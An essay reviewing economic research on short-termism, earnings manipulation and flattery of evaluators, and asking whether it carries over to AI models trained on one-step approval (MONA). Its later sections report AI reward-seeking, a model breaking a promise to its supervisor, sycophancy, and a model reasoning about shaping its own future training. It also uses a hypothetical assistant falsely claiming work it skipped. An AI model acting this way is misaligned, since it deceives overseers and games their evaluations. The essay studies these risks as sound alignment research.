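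In *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) therefore studied share buybacks and takeovers, whose long-run results are easier to value. A one-standard-deviation increase in vesting raised the chance of a buyback in a given month by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 24.5%, and the chance of announcing a takeover by 0.2 points, from an average of 5.7%. The same increase was associated with returns, relative to the market, that were 0.44% lower in each of the first two years after buybacks and about 0.25% lower after takeovers. Chief executives also tended to sell their own shares shortly after the company announced a buyback, which would be surprising if they thought the shares were undervalued.

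The software company Bazaarvoice is an example of how an executive can gain from a deal that later fails. In June 2012 it bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. Its share price rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of stock. The US Department of Justice sued on competition grounds the following January and forced Bazaarvoice to sell PowerReviews. The share price fell below $7.

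Investors apparently allow for some of this, but not all. In a 2013 draft of their study, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that share prices reacted less to a company narrowly beating forecasts when more shares were vesting. The poor returns after vesting-related buybacks and takeovers suggest that investors still paid too much. Real investors are less perceptive than those in Stein's model, and managers who can fool some of them presumably have even more reason to inflate earnings.

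Other studies follow companies that appear to have inflated earnings by cutting marketing and research. Mizik (2010), in *The Theory and Practice of Myopic Management*, found that these cuts lowered the companies' value in the long run. That study addresses the long-run damage more directly, but it infers from a company's accounts that a cut was short-sighted, whereas the vesting studies start with a change in the executive's incentives.

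### Companies that just meet the forecast

Terry compared American companies that just met analysts' profit forecasts with companies that just missed them. Far more companies land just above the forecast than just below it, which strongly suggests that some adjust their results to meet it. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at companies that just met the forecast, and spending on administration, sales and advertising grew 3.5 points more slowly. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference, as expected, because cutting it barely raises this year's profit and investors can easily see the cut. Growth in new patents over the next four years was 23 points lower at the companies that just met the forecast, which makes it less likely that they had merely recorded research spending under another label.

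Managers had reason to care about meeting the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs who narrowly met it received 3.6% more in total pay and were 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year. The average chance of leaving was 12.3%.

Terry does not treat these gaps as the effect of meeting a target, because companies choose whether to meet it, and those with stronger businesses can more easily absorb the cuts required. The gaps are most useful as a sign that manipulation is happening, while the vesting studies give better evidence that managers' incentives cause it.

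### What happened when regulators closed one route

After Enron collapsed, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 to make company accounts more trustworthy. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their accounts. Accrual manipulation became riskier, but investors and boards still rewarded managers for meeting earnings targets. If manipulation relocates when one form becomes riskier, real manipulation should have risen after the Act.

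Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, reported this switch in data on 8,157 companies from 1987 to 2005. To estimate accrual manipulation, they took the gap between a company's earnings and its operating cash flow, predicted that gap from the company's sales growth and its stock of buildings and equipment, and treated the unexplained remainder as the managers' choice. Accrual manipulation rose until 2002 and then fell significantly, while real manipulation declined and then rose significantly. The same switch appeared among companies that had barely reached an important benchmark, such as avoiding a loss, and so were the most likely to have adjusted their earnings.

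The finding became well known, but the timing of the change is weak evidence that the law caused it. The Act covered all listed companies in the US at once, leaving no similar group for comparison. The scandals had also frightened auditors and executives, who might have changed their behaviour without a new law. The measures are also rough, because a company can have unusual accruals or low research spending for honest reasons.

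Later work has weakened the case that managers simply switched from accrual to real manipulation. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) replicated the original study with mixed success. It supported many of the original conclusions, but the opposite trends depended on some analytical choices, and the substitution between the two methods was weaker after the Act. Other researchers found no move to real manipulation. They found that it fell after the new rules, in both the short and the long run, while accrual manipulation fell at first and then returned to its earlier level.

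The order of managers' decisions gives better evidence that one method substitutes for the other. In *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, Zang (2012) found that managers trade off the two methods according to their relative costs, and set accruals according to how much real manipulation has already raised earnings. If the scanner company needs another $2 million in earnings and its research cuts have supplied $1.5 million, the finance chief has only $0.5 million left to find at year end. This pattern doesn't depend on a single change in the law. In 2025, researchers still found the year-end adjustment, but they found limited evidence of a trade-off once they considered audit quality and national institutions.

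Narrower forms of scrutiny have had similar effects. Companies that receive a letter from the US securities regulator questioning their filings tend to use less accrual manipulation and more real manipulation over the next two years. Chan and colleagues (2015) studied companies that adopted clawbacks, rules that let a company take back executives' pay if it later has to correct its accounts. Accrual manipulation fell and real manipulation rose, but the total did not fall. Under a clawback, executives risk losing pay over a false figure, but not over an accurate one reached by cutting research. Because adoption was voluntary, the companies that adopted clawbacks may already have differed from those that didn't.

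Something similar happened in a public programme with no shareholders. The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke studied American job-training centres that the government judged partly on how many trainees had jobs when they left. The centres had some control over the official leaving date, so they could keep an unemployed trainee enrolled until a better moment. When officials changed the date on which they measured employment, they closed off that trick, but the centres adapted in ways that depended on how the new measure worked. Courty and Marschke also found that such gaming harmed the training.

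### Whether the total fell

A rule can prevent some manipulation and relocate the rest. If it removes $5 million of accrual manipulation and managers add $3 million of real manipulation, the rule has prevented $2 million and relocated $3 million. The clawback study comes closest to showing that total manipulation stayed the same. It is unclear whether the total fell after Sarbanes-Oxley, because researchers disagree about whether real manipulation went up or down.

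Total manipulation may also be the wrong measure, because the two methods do different amounts of damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar of accrual manipulation costs the company 5 cents in the long run and a dollar of real manipulation costs it 40 cents. A company that inflates earnings by $8 million through accruals and $2 million through research cuts loses $1.2 million. If a new rule changes those amounts to $3 million and $6 million, total manipulation falls from $10 million to $9 million, but the loss rises to $2.55 million. Cohen and colleagues were concerned about this because they regard real manipulation as harder to detect and more costly to shareholders.

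In *Information versus Investment* (2023), Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina estimated the size of this trade-off using a model in which managers can misreport earnings or distort investment. If regulation eliminated misreporting, managers in the model would distort investment instead. Investors would then learn less from reported earnings, companies would pay more for capital, and average company value would fall by 5.7%, with smaller effects on growth and social welfare. The researchers still concluded that the best level of regulation was above their estimate of the current level, so on these estimates regulators should make misreporting harder without eliminating it.

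These estimates come from a model and depend on how easily its managers can switch between methods. Evidence from real companies supports the direction of the effect better than its size. When accounting choices become riskier, managers under pressure often change real business decisions instead, especially if the reward for meeting the target stays the same. The share of manipulation that moves seems to vary from one reform to another.

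### How much short-termism costs

Even if short-term pressure distorts many decisions, the total harm could be small. Terry estimated the harm with a model of the whole economy, fitted to data on American companies. In the model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend too much on them if left alone. Boards respond by punishing missed profit targets, which raises the average company's value by about 1% even though it sometimes leads managers to cut worthwhile research.

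The economy as a whole still loses, because other companies learn from research they did not pay for. Terry estimates that short-term pressure lowers growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. He estimates the total welfare loss at about 1%, similar to common estimates of the loss from inflation.

The figure is often a useful indication of scale, but it doesn't show that short-term pressure damages the companies under it. In Terry's model, the pressure benefits shareholders and most of the harm falls on people outside the company, partly because he assumes that managers would otherwise spend too much on research. *Non-GAAP Reporting and Investment* instead estimates a loss to shareholders. It examines earnings that companies calculate by their own rules and report alongside the official figure, and puts the loss from managers' ability to distort them at just under 1% of average company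 value. The two estimates don't directly conflict, because the first measures the effect of removing the pressure to meet targets, while the second measures the effect of removing one way to meet them.

Some scholars think the problem has been exaggerated. The economist Steven Kaplan points out in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) that people have complained about short-termism for decades. If American companies had been neglecting the future all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have been high. The legal scholar Mark Roe argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that the stock market is not the main cause of the troubles people blame on it, and that research spending across the economy has risen, whereas severe short-termism should have reduced it.

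These arguments count heavily against the idea that short-termism is ruining American business, but less against smaller estimates of the harm. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be too small to notice among everything else that affects profits, and in Terry's model companies become more valuable even as growth slows. Research spending could also rise overall and still be lower than it would have been without short-term pressure.

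Some real manipulation may not be harmful. In *The Relation Between Earnings Management Using Real Activities Manipulation and Future Performance*, Gunny (2010) found that companies that used real manipulation and just met their earnings benchmarks later performed better than companies that had not used it and had missed or just met theirs. Meeting the target may have brought real benefits, such as a better reputation with customers and lenders, or managers may have made the cuts because they knew that good years were coming. The second explanation resembles the selection that Terry describes, in which strong companies can withstand cuts that weaker ones can't. These companies might have done even better without the cuts, so their later results don't show that the cuts did no harm.

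*Making the Numbers? "Short Termism" and the Puzzle of Only Occasional Disaster*, by Rahmandad, Henderson and Repenning, offers a possible explanation for how companies can make frequent cuts and still be generally healthy. In their model, a company's ability to compete depends on skills and equipment that it builds up slowly. As long as that ability stays above a threshold, an occasional cut to meet a target smooths earnings and does little lasting damage. Below the threshold, a cut weakens the company, which makes the next target harder to meet and leads to another cut. If this is right, the average harm across thousands of companies could be small even though short-term pressure had severely damaged a few that were already weak.

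## How people influence those who judge them

Most people at work depend on someone's opinion of them, which is closer than a profit figure to what a MONA evaluator gives. An employee who wants a better rating can do better work, but she can also pick tasks her supervisor will notice, agree with whatever he says, or do him personal favors.

In 1988 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed *influence activities*, meaning anything employees do to move an evaluator's assessment in their own favour. Drawing on their work, De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, distinguish productive influence activities from nonproductive ones. Productive activities are real work meant to impress the evaluator, such as extra effort on tasks he can see. Nonproductive ones are flattery and personal favours.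 Only the nonproductive kind is clearly manipulation, since the productive kind gets work done, though perhaps not the work the organisation most needs.

An organisation can't just stop listening to people who want something from it, because they often know the most about the decision. A director who refused to hear department heads argue for their budgets would miss what they know about their departments. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, recommended limiting managers' discretion, especially over decisions that matter a lot to employees but little to the organisation. For example, if a company assigns offices by length of service, nobody gains by lobbying for the corner one. Limiting discretion helps less with judging people's work, because those decisions matter to the organisation too.

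### Why a subordinate agrees with the boss

Employees may agree with their superiors even when nobody enjoys flattery. Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that a firm can give employees an incentive to conform just by trying to reward effort. When a supervisor has no objective measure of an employee's work, she can only compare his report with what she already believes.

In an invented example, a retailer asks an analyst whether a new shop will make money. At the outset, the chance that it will is 50%. If he spends a month studying the town, he gets the answer right 80% of the time. His boss has visited the town, and her hunch is right 70% of the time. The shop's results are years away, so she pays him a bonus if his answer matches her hunch.

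As long as he doesn't know his boss's hunch, the bonus rewards his effort fairly well, even though she doesn't see any of it. If he guesses, he earns the bonus half the time. If he studies the town and reports honestly, he earns it 62% of the time, because he and his boss are both right 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3).

Then suppose he overhears her make a remark about the town, and such remarks match her hunch 90% of the time. He can repeat the remark and collect the bonus 90% of the time without studying anything. If he studies anyway and finds the opposite, there is still an 85% chance that the remark matches her hunch, so he does better to hide his finding and repeat what she said.

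| How often the remark reveals the boss's hunch | Chance of a bonus without studying | Best chance after studying | Gain from studying |
|---|---|---|---|
| He hears no remark | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| 60% | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | None |

Once the remark is reliable more than 62% of the time, the analyst has no financial reason either to study or to report what he finds, so the retailer loses his information. With an honest analyst, the boss could make the right decision 80% of the time, but with a yes-man she can do no better than the 70% she would manage alone. She may also become overconfident. If two independent opinions agreed, they would be right about 90% of the time, but his agreement only repeats what she already thought.

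Raising the bonus wouldn't bring back the honest report, because it would also increase the reward for agreeing. Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to drop incentive pay and accept less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagreed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can secure both honesty and effort.

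The retailer's boss could try something like this by asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no. Suppose she asks the analyst how likely it is that her hunch favours the shop, and cuts his bonus by an amount that grows with the square of his error. His best answer is then his honest estimate. If her remark and his study were both against the shop, he would say 6%. If her remark was against it but his study favoured it, he would say 15%. Both answers predict that her hunch is against the shop, but she can tell from the number what he found. Studying also makes his estimates more accurate, which gives him a reason to study again. But she has to know quite precisely how reliable the study, the hunch and the remark are, and few bosses do.

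In Prendergast's argument, the evaluator sees only the worker's account, not the work or its results. The argument applies generally, but only if the worker can guess what the evaluator thinks. A chatbot whose user has just stated an opinion is in much the same position as the analyst after he hears the remark.

An adviser may slant his recommendation even when he wants almost the same thing as the person he advises. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser knows how good several projects are, and the decision-maker can choose one or reject them all. Because the adviser ignores what she would gain by rejecting them all, he tends to recommend projects that look better to her, sometimes even when another project would be better for both of them.

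*Set up for a Fall* provides some field evidence of how agreement affects the person who receives it, using surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and board members from 2001 to 2007. Chief executives who received a lot of flattery and agreement were more likely to keep their strategy when the company was doing badly. This could prolong the poor performance and may have made their dismissal more likely. These executives could see their companies' results, but that evidently wasn't enough to correct the effect. However, the study didn't assign flattery at random, and stubborn executives may attract more of it.

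### Civil servants who knew their evaluator

Influence activities are hard to study because people hide them, and because an employee who helps her supervisor may just be helpful. De Janvry and colleagues addressed this problem with an experiment in two Chinese provinces on 3,785 recent graduates working in rural townships as clerks, teachers and nurses on two-year contracts. Most wanted a permanent post, and their chances depended heavily on a supervisor's evaluation.

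Each graduate had two supervisors, a party leader and an administrative leader, who both gave her work. In 2017 the researchers randomly chose one of the two to evaluate her. They told two-thirds of the graduates at the start of the year which supervisor it was. They told the rest that a random draw at the end of the year would decide. They told the supervisors nothing about their roles.

The researchers describe the graduate's choice with a simple model. Let X be effort on work that both supervisors value, x effort on tasks that matter to only one of them, and u effort spent on flattering that supervisor. His assessment of her is

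α·X + x + u

where α is the weight he gives to the shared work. The organisation benefits from X and x but gets nothing from u. If the graduate knows who her evaluator is, all the effort she directs at him counts. If each supervisor is equally likely to decide, effort directed at one of them is worth half as much on average, while the shared work is worth the same as before. Hiding the evaluator should therefore move effort towards the shared work.

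When graduates knew which of their two supervisors was the evaluator, the evaluator rated them 0.31 points higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did, but there was no significant difference when they didn't know. The researchers chose evaluators at random, so the gap can't simply reflect more generous supervisors being made evaluators. About two-thirds of the supervisors of graduates who knew had not yet learned whether they were the evaluator when they gave their ratings, and the gap was almost the same among them. This suggests that the graduates' behaviour caused it.

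Hiding the evaluator also seems to have improved the graduates' work:

| Measure | Change when the graduate didn't know her evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' average rating (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the other supervisor (1 to 7) | +0.22 |
| Rating by the evaluator (1 to 7) | +0.05, not statistically significant |
| Monthly pay, including bonuses | +49 yuan, or about 2.3% |

Hiding the evaluator's identity improved colleagues' ratings of the graduates by about as much as the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. Those ratings had no influence on promotion, so the graduates had little reason to try to win over their colleagues. The evaluator's own rating, the only one that counted, hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at that rating would have concluded that hiding the evaluator's identity made no difference.

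Much of the influence was productive. Graduates who knew who would evaluate them said the evaluator gave them more of their tasks, and they were 7 percentage points more likely to say he had set their most important task. They also improved more in the areas he cared about. The evidence on flattery and favours is indirect. These graduates were 3 percentage points more likely to name their relationship with their supervisors as the hardest part of the job.

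Evaluators also gave higher ratings to graduates from their own home county, but only when the graduates knew who was evaluating them. Evaluators could recognise someone from home under either scheme, so the favouritism appears to have come less from the evaluators' loyalty than from the graduates being able to use the connection.

The supervisors saw much of the graduates' work and dealt with them regularly, but this didn't prevent the graduates from influencing them. The jobs did, however, produce few measurable results. The evidence is unusually good because the experiment was large and random assignment rules out most other explanations. About a quarter of the graduates dropped out of the study, often because someone had changed posts, but the dropout rate was similar under both schemes.

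The evidence is weaker on how much the work improved, because most of the measures are opinions and the bonuses depended partly on attendance and overtime. A graduate who stayed late to look busy might have impressed both supervisors and her colleagues, and earned a larger bonus. Hiding the evaluator's identity discourages only efforts aimed at one person, not tricks that work on everybody. De Janvry and colleagues add that it might not help where one supervisor is clearly the better judge. Their participants had an exceptionally strong reason to please, since a permanent post was at stake, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary jobs.

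### Forecasts that companies can beat

Executives can meet analysts' forecasts by raising earnings or by getting the analysts to lower the forecasts. Suppose a company will earn $1.00 a share and analysts expect $1.06. An executive hints that the quarter has been slow, the analysts cut their forecast to $0.99, and the company beats it by a cent. Investors tend to reward companies for beating the latest forecast, even when analysts have just lowered it.

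Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, looked for this pattern in American data from 1984 to 2001. Throughout the period, analysts' early forecasts were too high and came down as the announcement approached. The typical final forecast was still slightly too high in the 1980s, but from the early 1990s it was slightly too low, usually by about one cent a share. By then companies were paying executives more in share options, and a 1991 rule change allowed executives to exercise options and sell the shares immediately. Many companies let insiders trade only shortly after an earnings announcement, so executives had good reason to want earnings to beat the forecast.

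If this was the motive, forecasts should have been easiest to beat when insiders were about to sell. Richardson and colleagues tested this on 53,653 quarterly results. Companies met or beat the final forecast 66% of the time when directors and officers were net sellers in the 20 trading days after the announcement, compared with 54% otherwise. Insiders may simply sell after good news, so the researchers also looked only at quarters in which the first forecast had been too high. In those quarters, companies met or beat the final forecast 27% of the time when insiders then sold, compared with 21% when they didn't. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for the company's size, growth and profitability, including its profits over the following year.

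Nobody observed the conversations between executives and analysts, so the guidance is an inference. Some of these companies may have beaten the forecast by inflating their earnings instead. Later research found signs of downward guidance at companies that had just met the forecast, but no evidence of more guidance when managers sold shares. The fall in forecasts in this period is well documented, but it is less clear how much of it executives caused in order to sell their own shares.

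Analysts see a company's published results and hear its executives' account, but they rarely see the work itself. Their forecasts can also be distorted when they aren't fooled. Feng and McVay (2010) found that analysts who wanted to please a company's management gave its guidance more weight than it deserved. Their forecasts became less accurate, but on average their banks later won more of the company's business. According to a summary of other research by Washington University in St. Louis, analysts keep the official forecast low while passing the good news to clients through the text of their reports and their share-price targets. People who see only the forecast are misled, although the analyst knows better. Checking how well the analyst understands the company would not reveal this problem, because the distortion comes from what the analyst wants.

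An executive who hints that a forecast should be lower makes a later standard easier to meet, much as the travel assistant does with its thin list. An executive who cared only about the day of the hint would have no reason to give it, because a lower forecast is, if anything, bad for the share price.

### Favours and retaliation

Executives can also do analysts small favours. Westphal and Clement (2008), in *Sociopolitical Dynamics in Relations Between Top Managers and Security Analysts*, surveyed analysts about the personal and professional help they had received from executives, and 63% had received some, according to UT Austin News (*Business professors show that one good turn elicits better stock ratings*, 2007). The most common favour was an introduction to a manager at another company, followed by career advice. Others included meeting the analyst's clients and helping the analyst get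 into a private club.

Analysts who had received at least two favours from a company's executives were half as likely to downgrade it after poor results as those who had received none. When a company bought a business outside its main field, which investors usually dislike, favours reduced the chance of a downgrade by 65%. Executives tended to do more favours the further their company fell short of its earnings forecast. They also punished analysts who downgraded their company, for instance by not returning their calls, and Westphal and Clement argue that this may deter other analysts.

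These analysts could see the poor results, and the favours seem to have changed how they responded. The researchers controlled for how much analysts and executives socialised, so the favours weren't just a sign of friendship. But executives chose whom to help, and may have picked analysts who were already inclined to be lenient. The answers also date from the early 2000s, and International Business Times pointed out that analysts might not answer the same way today. Since 2003, American analysts have had to certify that their reports reflect their personal views, but an analyst who sincerely thinks better of a company because its chief executive has been kind to him could truthfully certify that.

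### Teachers' ratings and students' later results

Approval can also be misleading when no one is trying to win it. Universities often judge lecturers by their students' ratings, which show how good the teaching seems at the time. Comparing these ratings with what students learn is normally hard, because students choose their lecturers and can avoid a subject they were taught badly.

The US Air Force Academy avoids both problems because it assigns students to lecturers at random and then requires them to take further courses that build on the first. Carrell and West (*Does Professor Quality Matter?*, 2010) used records from 2000 to 2007 to follow students from introductory calculus into later mathematics, physics and engineering. Everyone taking calculus in a given semester sat the same exams, and the lecturers split the marking by question, so a lecturer couldn't favour his own students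 by marking generously.

Being taught by a lecturer one standard deviation better raised students' calculus results modestly, by about 5% of a standard deviation. Lecturers' effects on results in later courses varied by a similar amount. But the lecturers whose students did best in calculus were generally not the ones whose students did best afterwards. Less experienced lecturers tended to get better calculus results, while those with more than three years' experience got better results in the later courses.

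On all six student-rating questions that Carrell and West report, higher-rated lecturers had students who did better in calculus and worse in the later courses. When the researchers ranked the lecturers, ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with calculus results and −0.31 with later results. The lecturer who ranked last for later results ranked sixth for ratings.

The students saw the teaching and had some idea of how they were doing in calculus, but they could not see the later courses. Their ratings reflected something about how much calculus they could do in the exam, though they were a poor guide to what would still be useful a year or two later.

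Carrell and West could not establish why. Lecturers saw the exam in advance, so some may have taught to it, while more experienced colleagues covered the subject more broadly. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards. Only teaching to the exam would resemble gaming, and even then a lecturer might think she was helping her students.

Random assignment makes the comparison within the academy convincing, but the students were a selected military group taking compulsory courses, and the main results concern only calculus. The negative relationship between a lecturer's effect on calculus results and their effect on later results was also not statistically significant in the main model. An earlier version of the study, which covered more subjects, found only that ratings predicted later achievement poorly. It is safer to conclude that students' ratings were a poor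 measure of lasting learning, and that in calculus higher ratings may have gone with less of it.

The calculus exam tested objectively what students could do, and a lecturer's charm couldn't affect the marks. But good marks didn't predict good results later, so the exam was no better a guide than the students' ratings. Replacing the ratings with exam marks would have left the academy with much the same problem, because neither measured anything after the course ended.

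## Whether the evidence about people applies to trained models

Executives, civil servants and lecturers face some of the same pressures as a model that trains on approval, but none of them became who they are through that training. Anyone who argues from managers to models relies on four premises:

1. The judged party plans beyond the present evaluation.
2. The evaluator sees a signal of the action and not the action itself.
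3. The judged party knows things that the evaluator doesn't.
4. Pressure works through training in the same way as it works through a person's deliberate choices.

Few of the findings about people depend on all four premises. An executive who talks analysts into a lower forecast is preparing for a later announcement, so that finding depends on the first premise. The finding about yes-men doesn't, because a yes-man who repeats his boss's opinion to get this year's bonus isn't preparing for anything. It would therefore still belong in the comparison if the first premise is false for MONA, while the forecast finding would not.

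### Careers and single steps

A manager's career continues after each evaluation, but one-step training gives a model no credit for later scores. If a model's goals simply matched what its training rewarded, the first premise would be false.

A model's goals may not match its training, however. Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, two AI safety researchers who disagree about how useful short-sighted training would be, agree that it need not produce a short-sighted mind. Shah thinks a generally intelligent system trained this way isn't even particularly likely to be short-sighted. His main argument for approval is instead that small mistakes in it are unlikely to reward catastrophic behaviour. *Open Problems with Myopia* also distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, but says it is unclear precisely what myopic cognition is.

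In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes describes how long-term goals could develop anyway. To predict its auditors' scores, an AI has to form expectations about the future, because the auditors judge a proposal partly by what they think it will lead to. Proposals that the AI expects to turn out well usually score well, so it may come to want good outcomes as well as approval. For example, the travel assistant might come to want its users to reach their talks on time. Training on the next score strengthens this desire as long as it helps the assistant win approval.

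Byrnes accepts that training would correct a model that gave up some of its present score to benefit later steps. He worries about the first time the desire and the approval conflict, because a capable model might act on the desire successfully before any correction arrived. His argument assumes an AI that learns from reward and plans with a model of the world, roughly as he thinks human brains do, and that thinks at length within each step. Karnofsky, whose version of the proposal Byrnes was assessing, expects trouble from unintended goals to be noticeably less likely under this training than trouble from rewarding unintended outcomes.

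A model with short-sighted goals could also act as if it were planning ahead. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth step. An agent that cares only about its own step, and knows that this step is an early one, should press the button. If the agent can't tell which step it is at, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth, it expects to lose more than it gains and should not press it. A model that can't tell training from real use may be in a similar position. This thought experiment is about idealised reasoners and gives little evidence of how likely such behaviour is in practice.

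### Models that pursue reward

Three pieces of work from 2026 provide evidence about the goals that reinforcement learning produces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, in which a model forms an idea of its evaluator and acts on what it believes the evaluator rewards. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that the evaluator rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should satisfy the evaluator and answers 4.

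Most cases are harder to spot. A model that wants to please its evaluator and a model that wants to do what its users intend will behave identically whenever the evaluator rewards the intended behaviour. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore describes a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes:

- A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the evaluator prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
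- The researchers train one copy of the model under study on these documents and a second copy on documents in which the preferences are swapped.
- Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare their styles.

If each copy writes in the style that its own documents say the evaluator prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how an AI responds, so they give the copies no behaviour to imitate.

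The researchers applied this method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more strongly with the evaluator, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other parties against each other.

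The next experiment tested honesty by requiring a model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the evaluator rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time. When they said that the evaluator rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted finished tasks, it did so 9% of the time. For an early snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%. The late snapshot had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any documents, so the large effect came from the belief that the evaluator valued honesty. This is mildly encouraging for training on approval, because it suggests that a model will respond to an evaluator's standards, but it is much less encouraging about what the model would do when it thinks nobody is evaluating it.

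These results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the rise was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model. Yang and colleagues found that Olmo 3 did become more likely to agree with users' opinions during the same stage of training, so a model can apparently become more flattering without becoming a reward-seeker in this sense.

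Unlike MONA, the training behind the o3 results rewarded outcomes, such as whether a program passed its tests. Højmark and colleagues suspect that outcome-based training is the main cause of reward-seeking. But they also argue that keeping track of the evaluator is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward, and that reasoning applies to approval too. If anything, keeping track of the evaluator should be more useful when the score is someone's opinion than when it is a test result. Højmark and colleagues didn't measure reward-seeking in any model trained one step at a time on approval.

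Reward-seeking also doesn't require a long horizon. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the classic reward-seeker as pursuing a high score in the current episode. Under MONA an episode is one step, so such a reward-seeker would pursue only a high score on the current step. The o3 results therefore do little to support the first premise, although they matter for the fourth.

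*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) bears more directly on the first premise. It reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned about how its actions would influence later training. For example, the model considered that a bad action could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models. A model that reasons this way has something a little like a career, since it considers what will happen to it after the current evaluation.

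GLM-5.3 seemed to think the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training and so keep those goals.

Z.ai's training was close to the opposite of MONA. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used reinforcement learning in many varied simulated workspaces and split long records of the model's attempts into shorter segments for training. *GLM-5* (2026), on an earlier model in the family, also reports training on long-horizon interactions. So the finding shows that a current model can look beyond its present episode, but not that one-step training would cause it to do so.

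Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning developed out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If they are right, one-step training that first produced reward-seeking might produce this reasoning too. The scores would not discourage it, because a model that behaves well to protect its goals gets the same approval as one that behaves well without that motive.

More varied training may encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*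 reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still take over if the training is varied enough.

A short optimisation horizon may offer little protection against reward-seeking when the training tasks are varied. Suppose developers trained the travel assistant one step at a time on flights, hotels, visas and refunds. Working out what the evaluator likes would help with all four, even though no task lasted more than a step. Someone could test whether the short horizon helps by training two copies of a model on the same scores, one with ordinary RL and the other with MONA, and then applying the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3.

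For now, the first premise is unproven for MONA rather than false.

### What the evaluator cannot see

Investors see a company's earnings and few of the decisions behind them, whereas a MONA evaluator reads the proposed email or booking before anyone acts on it. The second premise could still apply to MONA, because an evaluator can see an action clearly without seeing what it would sacrifice.

Stein's model addresses this problem, and it applies to MONA more closely than the phrase "short-term pressure" suggests. A share price is a current estimate of a company's long-run value, and in Stein's model that estimate is correct on average. Managers still give up worthwhile investments, because investors base the estimate on current earnings, which managers can raise by cutting investment in ways investors don't see. Asking evaluators to think about the long run, as MONA does, therefore doesn't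 solve the problem.

Suppose the travel assistant has ten minutes for each hotel booking. It can phone the hotel to check that the lift works, which leaves no trace in its proposal, or it can write a better account of the neighbourhood. The evaluator may understand that a broken lift would ruin the trip for a user in a wheelchair, but she can't reward a check that she can't see, so the better account gets the higher score. If the assistant simply claimed to have phoned, she couldn't verify that either. Even if she knew that assistants skip such checks and lowered all her scores to allow for it, an assistant that did phone the hotel would still score lower than one that wrote the better account.

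This kind of manipulation doesn't depend on the first premise. Stein's managers do look ahead, but looking ahead is what restrains them, because they will still own some of their shares when the costs arrive. The more shares they expect to sell at the current price, the more they borrow from next year's earnings, as the formula from the earlier example shows:

| Share of holdings sold at the current price | Next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed |
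|---|---|
| 5% | $1.45 |
| 50% | $7.70 |
| 90% | $60.50 |
| 100% | No limit |

A model trained with MONA is roughly like the manager in the last row, because what happens later never affects the score for its step. No real manager or AI model could borrow without limit, because a company has only so much research to cut and a booking takes only so many minutes. Still, the model of managers suggests that a short horizon could make sacrifices of later results more common when the evaluator can't see them.

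If investors could observe every investment, Stein's managers would have no reason to cut good ones. Developers can get closer to this than investors can, since they can often record everything a model does within a step. An evaluator with a record of the assistant's calls can see whether it phoned the hotel. If she also knows that the call was worth making, the comparison with Stein's managers fails in this case. But records of long tasks can be too long for anyone to read in full.

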